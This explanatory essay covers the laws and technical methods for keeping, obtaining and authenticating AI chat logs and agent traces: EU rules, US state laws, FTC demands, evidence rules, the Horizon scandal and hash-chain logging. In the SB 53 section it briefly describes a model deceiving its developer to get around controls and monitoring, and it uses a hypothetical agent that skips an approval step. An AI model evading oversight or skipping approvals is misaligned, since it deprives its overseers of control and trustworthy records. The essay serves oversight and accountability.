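The Act lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as a camera network that recognizes faces. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Because no such list covers a program that ranks job applicants, its maker might record the time, version and result of each ranking but not the prompt or the model's answer, and argue that this was enough. The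 technical standards that should eventually add detail are late.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, to keep its logs (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organizations that use the system in their work (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and privacy law can change the period. Regulators can ask for the logs, but the Act gives a rejected applicant no right to them.

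Six months is much longer than the 30 days most API logs last, but it is short compared with the time people take to sue. An applicant like Derek Mobley, who sued after more than 100 rejections, could find the earliest logs already deleted.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for uses the Act lists itself, such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. A week before the first date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for the products. The regulation's stated reasons are late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

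It also exempts most systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Companies can keep selling new copies of an exempt system. A hiring tool built on a frontier model will probably change before long, but its maker could argue that swapping in a newer model is not a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design does not change.

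### Why a frontier chatbot usually falls outside

A system's risk category depends mainly on its intended purpose, not on how capable the model is. The list of high-risk uses includes neither general conversation nor paying suppliers, so the logging rules would not cover the wholesaler's agent even after 2027.

The Act would cover an agent built to rank job applicants, but the duty to keep the agent's logs might not apply to the model's developer. If a software firm builds the agent on another company's model, the firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The model's developer is neither, yet its servers may hold the fullest record. The Act requires the firm and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the firm needs, and the 2026 regulation made breaches of that requirement finable. A careful firm would use the agreement to get copies of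 the traces. An employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a hiring tool can become the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a conference paper, argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough where people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about who is responsible for what, or to people failing to exercise oversight. In the wholesaler's dispute, for example, the trace might contain the word "approved" without showing whether the person who approved the payment saw the invoice or only the agent's one-line summary of it. The criticism is fair, though the Act doesn't yet clearly require even the tool calls to be logged for most high-risk systems.

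### What the Commission can demand from model developers

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models were not postponed. *Article 91* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists August 2, 2026 as their start date. Before then, the AI Office could deal with developers only informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The European Commission can use Article 91 of the EU AI Act to demand the documents that the Act requires developers to write about how they built, trained and tested a model. Developers of the most capable models must also document serious incidents. Many have signed a voluntary code of practice that includes keeping incident records for at least five years. Neither the Act's documentation requirements nor the code covers ordinary chats.

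The Commission can also demand "any additional information" it needs to check whether a developer is complying with the Act. That could include output logs, or counts drawn from them, if the developer relied on them to assess its model's risks. But Article 91 doesn't require developers to keep logs, so one that deleted its API traffic after 30 days could truthfully answer that it had none.

If the documents are not enough, the European Commission can examine the model itself. *Article 92* allows the Commission to evaluate models to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts and require access to the model through an API or to its source code.

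The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows that access to include the model's weights, the servers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can access. This is far more than the supervised reading of code that Cybergenetics offered Corey Pickett's expert, or the room of laptops that OpenAI set up for the publishers.

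The same regulation lets the Commission make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. Otherwise the developer could see the test questions and prepare the model for them. But the Commission may then hold the only record of its own tests. A developer accused of breaking the Act gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the Commission's file. With logging off, they would have to rely on the evaluators' notes being complete, just as people outside AI companies usually have to rely on the companies' records.

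An evaluation could measure how often a model skips an approval step, but it couldn't show what the wholesaler's agent did on the night of the payment. The Commission would also need grounds under the Act to conduct one, and a single misdirected payment is not a systemic risk.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that refuses a request, supplies incomplete or misleading information, or denies access to a model risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

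### Orders to keep a chatbot's records

The regulation that postponed the logging rules also gave the AI Office a new power over chatbots and agents. Under Article 75a, the Office can make a company retain "all data and documents" that the Office considers necessary for checking compliance with the Act. Such a requirement resembles Judge Wang's preservation order against OpenAI, but the Office can impose it without a lawsuit.

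The power covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It also covers AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. If the wholesaler had bought its agent from a software firm unrelated to the model's developer, a national regulator would normally be in charge.

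The AI Office can use the power only to check compliance with rules that apply to the system. Few rules apply to a general chatbot, but they include the Act's bans on certain practices. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not designed for that purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. To find out whether the safeguards work, an investigator would want the prompts, the images and the filter's decisions. The AI Office could order the company to keep these records instead of deleting them on its usual schedule.

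Such an order would also avoid the conflict between Wang's order and European privacy law. Because it would be made under EU law, it would give the company a valid reason to refuse a user's request to erase their data. The company could still ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the order.

The Office can ask for information by "simple request" or by formal decision. A company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. It has to reply to a formal decision. The Office can also inspect business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. Much of an American developer's data will be on servers outside the EU, but the regulation also allows remote inspections.

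A company that refuses some of these demands can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses, which is about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. The list of refusals that lead to daily penalties does not specifically include ignoring an order to retain data, although that can lead to an ordinary fine of up to 3% of annual turnover. This makes some sense, since a daily penalty pressures a company to hand over what it has but can't recover a deleted log.

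People outside the AI Office would see little of what it collected. The Office may use the information only to enforce the AI Act. It must publish its decisions on non-compliance, with the company's name and the main findings, but must take confidentiality into account. A wholesaler or a bereaved family can file a complaint asking for an investigation, but they can't make the Office open one, and they have no right to the logs it obtains.

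### The presumption of defect in European product law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), works through lawsuits and changes the rules for them. It replaces rules from 1985 on compensation for defective products and expressly treats software as a product. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, so some details will differ between countries.

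The new directive's original text covered products put on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive covered those put on the market before that day. Neither directive would have covered a product launched on 9 December. A correction published in May 2026 changed the date to 8 December, which closed the gap. A model released in November 2026 stays under the old rules, although a substantial later change to it might bring it under the new ones.

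Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical or medically recognized psychological injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. The directive would therefore help a family in Europe in the Raines' position, but not the wholesaler, which is a company that lost money.

Suppose a company launches a health chatbot in Germany in February 2027. A man who has missed several doses of his heart medicine asks it how much to take. He follows the answer and spends two weeks in the hospital. He has a screenshot of the answer but not of the conversation before it, and he sues the company.

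Under Article 9, he must first present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, which the screenshot and his medical records should do. The court then orders the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. He might ask for the full conversation, the model version, the system prompt and any earlier reports of the same error. The court must consider trade secrets and other people's interests, which might keep other users' chats out of the case. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. A similar rule might have helped the New York publishers when OpenAI told them it had no documentation for some fields in its logs.

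If the company fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the chatbot was defective. The man must still prove that he was injured. The court also presumes that the defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect, and an overdose is a typical result of wrong dosage advice. The company can rebut either presumption, for example by proving that he took a much larger dose than the chatbot recommended.

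### Refusing to disclose and having nothing to disclose

The presumption applies regardless of why the company failed to disclose the evidence, so the German claimant would not need evidence of intent. An American federal judge, by contrast, must find intent before ordering an adverse inference about lost electronic records.

The difference is smaller if the company has the log but disobeys an order to produce it. An American judge can then treat the defect as established under Rule 37(b), also without finding intent. The judge has discretion over the penalty, however, whereas the European court must apply the presumption.

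The outcome is less clear if the company deleted the conversation after 30 days, before anyone complained. The claimant could argue that the reason for failing to disclose doesn't matter, and that companies would otherwise benefit from deleting early. The company could answer that Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and that it cannot disclose a log that no longer exists. The company's reading fits the wording better. The directive contains no duty to preserve evidence and sets no retention period, although injured people have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. National courts may apply their own rules on destroyed evidence, and it could be years before the EU's Court of Justice settles the question.

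Without the log, the man could use another part of Article 10. The court must presume a defect if he shows that one is likely but technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for him to prove it. He would probably rely on the screenshot and tests of the same model version, if it still exists.

Breaking the AI Act's logging rule can also affect a claim under the directive. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and the directive's preamble gives the lack of a legally required logging function as an example. Once Article 12 of the AI Act applies, the maker of a high-risk medical system that can't record its own operation could therefore lose in court partly because the log is missing. No logging rule applies to a general chatbot, so a missing log wouldn't trigger the presumption.

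Britain has adopted neither law, so claimants there mostly depend on ordinary disclosure. A narrow exception covers the deaths of children. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a coroner's investigation can lead Ofcom, the communications regulator, to order online services to keep information about how the child used them. The exception applies to services regulated under the Online Safety Act, and whether a chatbot is one of them has depended on its features.

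### Incident reports in California and New York

American states have concentrated on publication and reporting. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main requirements: developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

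Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement", and say whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer does not have to attach the agent trace, so state officials would have nothing in the report to check the description against. The developer does not have to keep the trace afterwards either.

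The definition of a critical safety incident excludes nearly every dispute discussed so far. One category is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways. The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed eight victims and injured 27 people, so it would fall below the casualty threshold, and the wholesaler's $200,000 is far below the damage threshold. Two other categories require a death or an injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or by loss of control over the model. A long, harmful conversation would be hard to describe as either.

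The remaining category is closer to what safety researchers worry about. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The evidence would be almost entirely logs, such as the model's reasoning text, its tool calls and the monitor's alerts. But the developer decides whether the risk rose enough to require a report, and if it decides that it didn't, it doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company.

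The law's main record-keeping rule covers published documents. A developer may redact trade secrets and certain other sensitive material from its framework and reports, but must keep the unredacted text for five years. That record of what the company wrote about its model could be useful in a later lawsuit, but the logs needed to check whether it was accurate may be deleted within a month.

The public sees even less than the state does, because incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act (California Legislature). Starting in 2027, the state must instead publish yearly summaries without identifying details. The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). These penalties also apply to materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Proving that a statement was false would probably require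 internal records, but SB 53 gives the attorney general no special access to them.

Employees may be the people most likely to bring such records to light. The law, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. An engineer who had seen a trace that contradicted the company's report could tell the attorney general that the trace existed. The state would then know exactly what to request, which was the hardest thing for the plaintiffs in the algorithm cases to work out.

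New York's RAISE Act is similar in scope to California's law but gives developers less time to report safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's. From January 1, 2027, large developers must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties for violations, including false statements, of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones.

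The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, had a stronger rule on records. Developers would have had to keep enough detail about their safety tests for someone else to repeat them, for as long as a model was in use plus five years. The rewritten bill seems to have dropped this rule. It would have given investigators something to compare with a developer's published results, though it wouldn't have preserved any user's chats. Like California's law, the RAISE Act has no general requirement to keep output logs or agent traces.

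### How a Federal Trade Commission demand works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask for logs without an AI law, because it enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and can investigate before it accuses anyone. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reported that the FTC had confirmed sending demands to both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received such demands.

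The usual tool in a consumer protection case is a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. It can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath, and must describe the conduct under investigation. The company's lawyers meet the agency's staff to negotiate the scope. If they can't agree, the company can ask the commissioners, normally within 20 days, to narrow or cancel the demand.

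The FTC can't itself punish a company for refusing a demand. It has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the court can hold the company in contempt if it still doesn't comply. Judges rarely deny these requests. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate just to satisfy itself that nobody is breaking the law, as long as the demand is within its authority, reasonably definite and relevant. The FTC therefore avoids the wholesaler's circular problem, because it doesn't have to show what the traces will reveal before it can see them.

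A demand covers existing records and doesn't make a company log anything new. But a company that receives one has to stop deleting relevant material, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. As with Rule 37(e), the prosecutor would have to prove intent.

The FTC has long required companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims in their advertising before making them. This requirement is well suited to claims about how often a model does something. If the wholesaler's developer had advertised that its agent almost never skips an approval step, the agency could ask what the claim was based on, then demand the test results and a sample of traces. A developer without such evidence would violate the requirement even if the claim were true.

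If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it could prevent the FTC from obtaining the contents of users' conversations. The Act generally requires a criminal search warrant for those contents, which the FTC can't get because it is a civil agency. The FTC could still demand incident reports, test results, internal messages and statistics, or ask users to consent to the disclosure of their conversations. The news reports don't say whether the demands to Anthropic and OpenAI include users' conversations.

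The wholesaler could report the developer to the FTC, but the agency doesn't resolve individual disputes and would not share its findings with the wholesaler. The law exempts material obtained through these demands from public records requests. The FTC publishes its complaint and any order if an investigation leads to a lawsuit or settlement, but the public may learn nothing if it ends without action. In privacy cases, FTC orders have often lasted 20 years and required regular outside assessments. An order against an AI developer could similarly require it to keep specified logs, a duty that no American statute described here imposes on the industry.

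## Proving that a log is authentic and complete

A law or court order can make a developer hand over a log, but the recipient still has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose the developer in the wholesaler's dispute produces a trace with the line "Approval received, 11:42 p.m." Someone may have changed that line after the payment. The trace may be missing a later line in which the agent raised the amount from $2,000 to $200,000. Or the line may be unaltered but wrong, because the agent mistook an out-of-office reply for approval.

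Whether a log has been altered, whether it is complete and whether it is accurate are separate questions, and evidence that answers one often doesn't answer the others. The developer can raise all three about the wholesaler's own copy of the trace, which is stored on disks the wholesaler controls.

### How American courts admit machine records

Federal judges require fairly little proof that a record is authentic before they let a jury see it. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), the party offering an item needs only enough evidence "to support a finding" that the item is what the party claims. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the log genuine. An engineer's testimony that the file came from the developer's logging system would normally be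 enough. If the wholesaler offers a log that the developer produced, the developer will rarely be able to call it a fake.

Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a machine-made record by describing the process or system that made it and showing that this process or system "produces an accurate result". The drafters gave X-rays as a familiar example and the computer as a more recent one.

Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a party authenticate a log without a live witness if a qualified person certifies in writing that the electronic system produces accurate records. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) gives the example of a company whose website a hacker attacked. The company's server automatically logged every connection. An expert certifies how the log works, and the company sends the certificate and the log to the other side before trial.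 If the other side doesn't dispute the system's reliability in time, the expert doesn't have to appear. A developer's engineer could certify an API log in the same way, so the wholesaler's lawyers would have to object early if they wanted to question the engineer.

Rule 902(14) covers copies, which are usually authenticated with a hash value, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents and that changes if anyone alters even one character. According to the rule's official note, quoted by Law Journal Newsletters (2018), if the values for the original and the copy match, it is "highly improbable" that the two differ. But the values would also match if an engineer had edited the log before the expert copied it.

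A certificate doesn't overcome a hearsay objection, which is an objection to using an out-of-court statement to prove that what it says is true. A time stamp isn't hearsay because no person made it, but a user's prompt may be. In *United States v. Browne*, a federal appeals court held that Facebook's business records could confirm that certain accounts exchanged chats at certain times. The contents of the chats were not business records, because Facebook didn't check or rely on what its users wrote. The prosecution also had to prove that the defendant was the person using the account. Similarly, a log showing that an employee's account sent the word "approved" doesn't prove that the employee typed it.

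Judges don't always separate authenticity from accuracy. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss the rule. One court held that data on a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating because the certificates didn't address the system's accuracy. Another refused to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages in advance, partly because the certificate did nothing to establish their reliability. The essay treats this overlap as a flaw in the rule, since authentication is supposed to require little proof. But the overlap helps someone who distrusts a log, because the judge then has a reason to ask early whether the system works.

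Neither rule requires a party to show that a log is complete. A party that suspects gaps has to look for them in discovery, for example by asking how the system numbers its entries and comparing the log with records from other systems.

### Proposed Rule 707

In 2025, the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules proposed Rule 707, a stricter test for machine-generated evidence that is offered without an expert but would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702's standards for expert testimony, which require sufficient facts and reliable methods. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) was worried about witnesses who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program without knowing how it worked. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, writes in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*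 (2026) that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

Most commenters thought the phrase "machine-generated" in proposed Rule 707 was too broad. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover only the products of artificial intelligence and to require an expert except in unusual cases. It then decided to consult technology experts before publishing the new version. The U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) did not include Rule 707 that August, and the rule can't take effect before December 2029. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

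The rule would apply to few model logs anyway. A trace offered to show that the agent called the bank's payment service records an event, not an opinion. A safety score offered to prove that a conversation was dangerous is much closer to an opinion, as is a classifier's count of skipped approvals across 30,000 traces. For such evidence, the draft's official note would have judges consider "what records the system keeps, what is deleted", and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result. A company that wanted to use its classifier's findings in court would then have a good reason to keep the logs behind them.

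The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes. A party claiming that generative AI had fabricated an item would first have to present evidence of the fabrication, and the other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft covers text, so it would apply to a chat log fabricated with AI, but not to one that an engineer had edited by hand. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists warning signs that the committee's reporter has suggested, including inconsistent time stamps, a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody. These signs would matter more for logs than for photographs, because text has no lighting or compression marks for an expert to examine.

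The committee has not seen an urgent need for the rule. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced a deepfake challenge. As Brinsa describes it, the survey covered photographs, video and audio, so it doesn't measure how often anyone disputes a log.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The best-known failure of computer evidence involved Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and ran for Britain's state-owned Post Office. Branches began using it in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for the shortfalls that Horizon reported. It sued some of them and prosecuted others itself. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data, about 700 of them in the Post Office's own prosecutions.

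A change in English law had made such cases easier to win. Until 2000, anyone using a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended dropping this requirement because it was hard to satisfy for complex systems and did little good. Parliament repealed it just as Horizon was reaching the branches. Judges then relied on an older presumption that a machine works properly unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

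A defendant could rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence needed to do so. Fujitsu had a log of known errors, its engineers' fault reports, and an audit store that recorded the transactions at every branch. Subpostmasters could see only the reports available to them in Horizon. The Post Office could order extracts from the audit store, up to a yearly limit in its contract, but in many prosecutions it never did.

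Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010, accused of stealing £74,000. Her lawyers had asked for more of the data, and judges refused to stop the case over the missing data. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

The records came out mainly because 555 people, most of them subpostmasters, brought a civil case, *Bates v Post Office*. In the Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, the judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in the Horizon computer system had caused shortfalls in branch accounts many times, and that the original version, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust". The next version was better but still had a significant number of bugs.

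Fraser found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete a branch's transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. In the original version of the system, a transaction that Fujitsu inserted could look as if it had come from the branch.

Fujitsu's records of its own staff's actions were also incomplete. Until 2015, the log of its most privileged users showed when they had signed in and out but not what they had changed. An investigator could therefore tell that someone could have altered an account, but not whether they had.

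Horizon's audit store used checksums, which are codes similar to hash values, to protect against tampering. Fujitsu's witnesses cited them in court as proof of the data's integrity. But a checksum can't detect a shortfall that a bug created before the data reached the store, or a mistake in the export. In 2010, Fujitsu discovered that the spreadsheets it extracted for court cases could list the same transaction twice.

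The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming the presumption in criminal cases, but no replacement appears to have become law. The main difficulty is deciding which evidence a new rule should cover. If prosecutors had to prove the reliability of every computer, they would need to do it for each text message and breath test, so the ministry suggested keeping the presumption for such routine evidence.

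A group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall had earlier proposed a two-stage approach. The party relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known faults and its security and change records. It would have to prove the system reliable only if those documents gave reason to doubt it. This would have helped Misra far more than an extra certificate, and it seems better than the old rule because it makes the company disclose the evidence a defendant needs instead of a form stating that the system worked properly.

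If the wholesaler sued in England, a reform limited to criminal cases would not help it. In an American court, the developer would at least have to offer some evidence that its logging system was accurate, but a certificate from its own engineer might be enough. In either country, the wholesaler should ask for the fault reports on the logging software along with the log.

### How a hash chain catches a changed entry

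Horizon's checksums show that the protection such codes give depends largely on who holds them and when they receive them. A tamper-evident log is designed to let someone with one short code detect later changes, even if the log is very large.

The simplest design is a hash chain. It uses a hash function, H, which turns an input of any length into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives a code of 32 bytes. The code for each entry depends on the entry itself and on the previous code:

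h(i) = H(h(i − 1), entry i)

Each code therefore depends on every earlier entry. In a toy version small enough to check by hand, each entry has a number and the starting code is zero. Each new code is the previous code multiplied by 31, plus the entry's number, reduced to its remainder after division by 997. In the second entry, 45 means "approval skipped" and 46 means "approval received".

| Entry | Number | Original code | Code after the change |
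|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads the invoice | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2. Approval step | 45, changed to 46 | 774 | 775 |
| 3. Agent sends the payment | 200 | 266 | 297 |
| 4. Run ends | 7 | 277 | 241 |

If someone at the developer changes 45 to 46 but leaves the stored codes alone, anyone who repeats the arithmetic will get 775 for the second entry, where the log has 774. A more careful person would recalculate that code and all the later ones, which would make the log consistent again but change its final code from 277 to 241. The wholesaler could catch this if it had received the original final code on the night of the payment.

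The toy function is much too weak for real use, because someone could also change the third entry from 200 to 169 and the log would still end in 277. Nobody has published a practical way to find a second change that cancels out the first with SHA-256.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inefficient for checking one entry in a large log. To connect the first of 20 million entries to the final code, the wholesaler would need data from every entry in between. Even if the developer sent only a 32-byte hash in place of each entry, the hashes would total about 640 megabytes.

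A Merkle tree solves this by combining the hashes in pairs. If a log has four entries, the computer hashes each one to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then hashes *a* and *b* together to get *ab*, and *c* and *d* together to get *cd*. Finally, it hashes *ab* and *cd* together to get a single code, called the root.

Suppose the wholesaler has the root and wants to check the second entry. The developer sends the entry with two hashes, *a* and *cd*. The wholesaler hashes the entry to get *b*, combines it with *a* to get *ab*, and combines that with *cd*. If the result matches the root, the entry was in the log when the developer calculated the root. The wholesaler learns nothing useful about the other three entries.

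Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 20 million entries needs a proof of at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes, because doubling a single entry 25 times gives about 34 million. A similarly short proof can show that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. Web browsers have used this design for more than a decade in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates used to verify websites' identities. These logs make it much harder to issue a false certificate secretly.

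The same method could have exposed the substituted chats in OpenAI's 20-million-chat sample as soon as the publishers received them. If OpenAI had computed a root over the stored chats when the publishers selected them and sent it to them that day, every replacement would have failed the check. A judge could add this step to a preservation order at little cost by requiring the developer to hash the segregated logs every night and send the root to the other side.

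### What the codes don't prove

The codes protect a log only after someone outside the company receives a code. If the developer rewrites the trace an hour after the payment and sends its first root to an outsider the next morning, the false version will pass every later check. The developer could also keep two logs and send different roots to different people, who would notice only if they compared the roots.

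The codes also can't reveal an event that never entered the log. Numbering the entries makes a later deletion visible, because the numbers then skip, but it doesn't help if the logging software crashed during the payment run or an engineer switched it off. Horizon's log of its privileged users had this weakness, since no later check could recover actions that the software hadn't recorded.

A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. This is a particular problem with agents, because their logs include text written by a model. If an agent summarizes an out-of-office reply as "approval received" and the software stores only the summary, the hash chain will preserve the error. The log should therefore store the reply exactly as it arrived and label the summary as written by the model.

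### Checkpoints, receipts, custody and secure hardware

The cheapest way to expose a rewritten log is to regularly publish its root, called a checkpoint, in a place the developer can't change. Surety began doing this in 1995 by printing a weekly code in the classified pages of the *New York Times*. One 32-byte checkpoint an hour adds up to about 280 kilobytes a year. The developer can still rewrite entries made since the last checkpoint, so shorter intervals give better protection. A checkpoint usually includes the number of entries, which would reveal how much traffic the developer handles, and a company may consider that a business secret.

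Checkpoints don't catch a request that the developer left out from the start, but a signed receipt can. With each answer, the developer's server would send a short statement, signed with the developer's secret key, containing the time, the model version, an entry number and a hash of the request and answer. If the entry is later missing from the log, the wholesaler can show the receipt. If the wholesaler edits its own copy of the exchange, that copy will no longer match the hash in the receipt. A signature takes about 64 bytes, and a server can make thousands a second.

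The bigger drawback of receipts is legal exposure, because a developer that signs millions of them gives its customers evidence to use against it. Someone also has to keep the receipts. That is realistic for a business's software, but for a teenager using a phone it is realistic only if the app does it automatically. Records that the user never receives, such as safety scores and staff decisions, would need checkpoints instead.

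Checkpoints and receipts cannot restore a deleted log. Recovering it requires a full copy held by an independent custodian, such as a cloud provider, an auditor or an escrow company. The developer would pay for storage, and another organization would hold users' conversations, giving thieves another target. Encrypting the copy and splitting the key between the developer and the custodian would reduce that risk, but either could then block access by refusing to cooperate. Keeping a full copy seems hard to justify for ordinary chats, but more reasonable for agents that can move money, because their traces contain less private conversation and their mistakes cost more.

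Secure hardware addresses another weakness, which is that the developer controls the software that writes the log. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's operator can't normally read or change, and can sign a statement identifying the program. An outsider could use that statement to confirm that the approved logging software wrote an entry. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model's throughput fell by 4 to 8% when it ran on a graphics chip in this mode.

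The protection is weakest against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the signing keys. A developer has that access in its own data center, so the hardware gives better assurance when a cloud company with no stake in the dispute operates it.

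### Measured costs for AI agents

Researchers have begun to build such logs for agents. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a program that runs on the user's own computer and records an agent's actions in a Merkle tree. The typical action took less than 1.3 milliseconds to process, and the program could handle about 400 actions a second. In a log of 10,000 entries, the proof that an entry belonged was 448 bytes long (14 hashes). An agent usually waits seconds for a model's answer, so its user wouldn't notice the delay. But the log covers only actions that go through the program, and the user who owns the computer could still delete it.

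The wholesaler might prefer a method that doesn't need the developer's help. In *VET Your Agent* (2025), Grigor and colleagues tested one that uses the encrypted connection between an agent and the model's API. An independent notary helps set up the encryption, so neither the notary nor the agent's owner has the whole key while the data arrives. The notary can then vouch that an answer came from the developer's server without reading it. API calls made this way typically took up to three times as long as direct calls, which would be annoying for a chatbot but acceptable for an agent that pays a few invoices a night. The method authenticates only what the server sent, so it can't show which model version produced the answer.

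A simpler version is already in wide commercial use. CloudTrail, Amazon's record of activity in its customers' cloud accounts, can produce a signed summary every hour with hashes of that hour's log files and a link to the previous summary. It records calls to the models that Amazon hosts, so a wholesaler using Claude through Amazon could prove when its software called the model and that nobody had edited the record since. CloudTrail doesn't normally record the prompts and answers, which customers have to log separately.

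The cost of hashing is therefore not a convincing reason for a large developer to refuse. Hashes for 20 billion chats would fit on one ordinary disk, at 640 gigabytes. But a developer gains little by making its own records easier to use against it, and the EU AI Act's logging rules don't specify tamper-evident logs. The most likely customers for such logs are businesses that can insist on them in a contract.

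### Deleting and redacting without breaking the log

A log that nobody can change can still accommodate a user's right to have a conversation erased. The usual solution is to store the conversation outside the log's hash tree and put only its hash inside. When the user deletes the chat, the developer erases the text and leaves the hash, so every other entry can still be verified.

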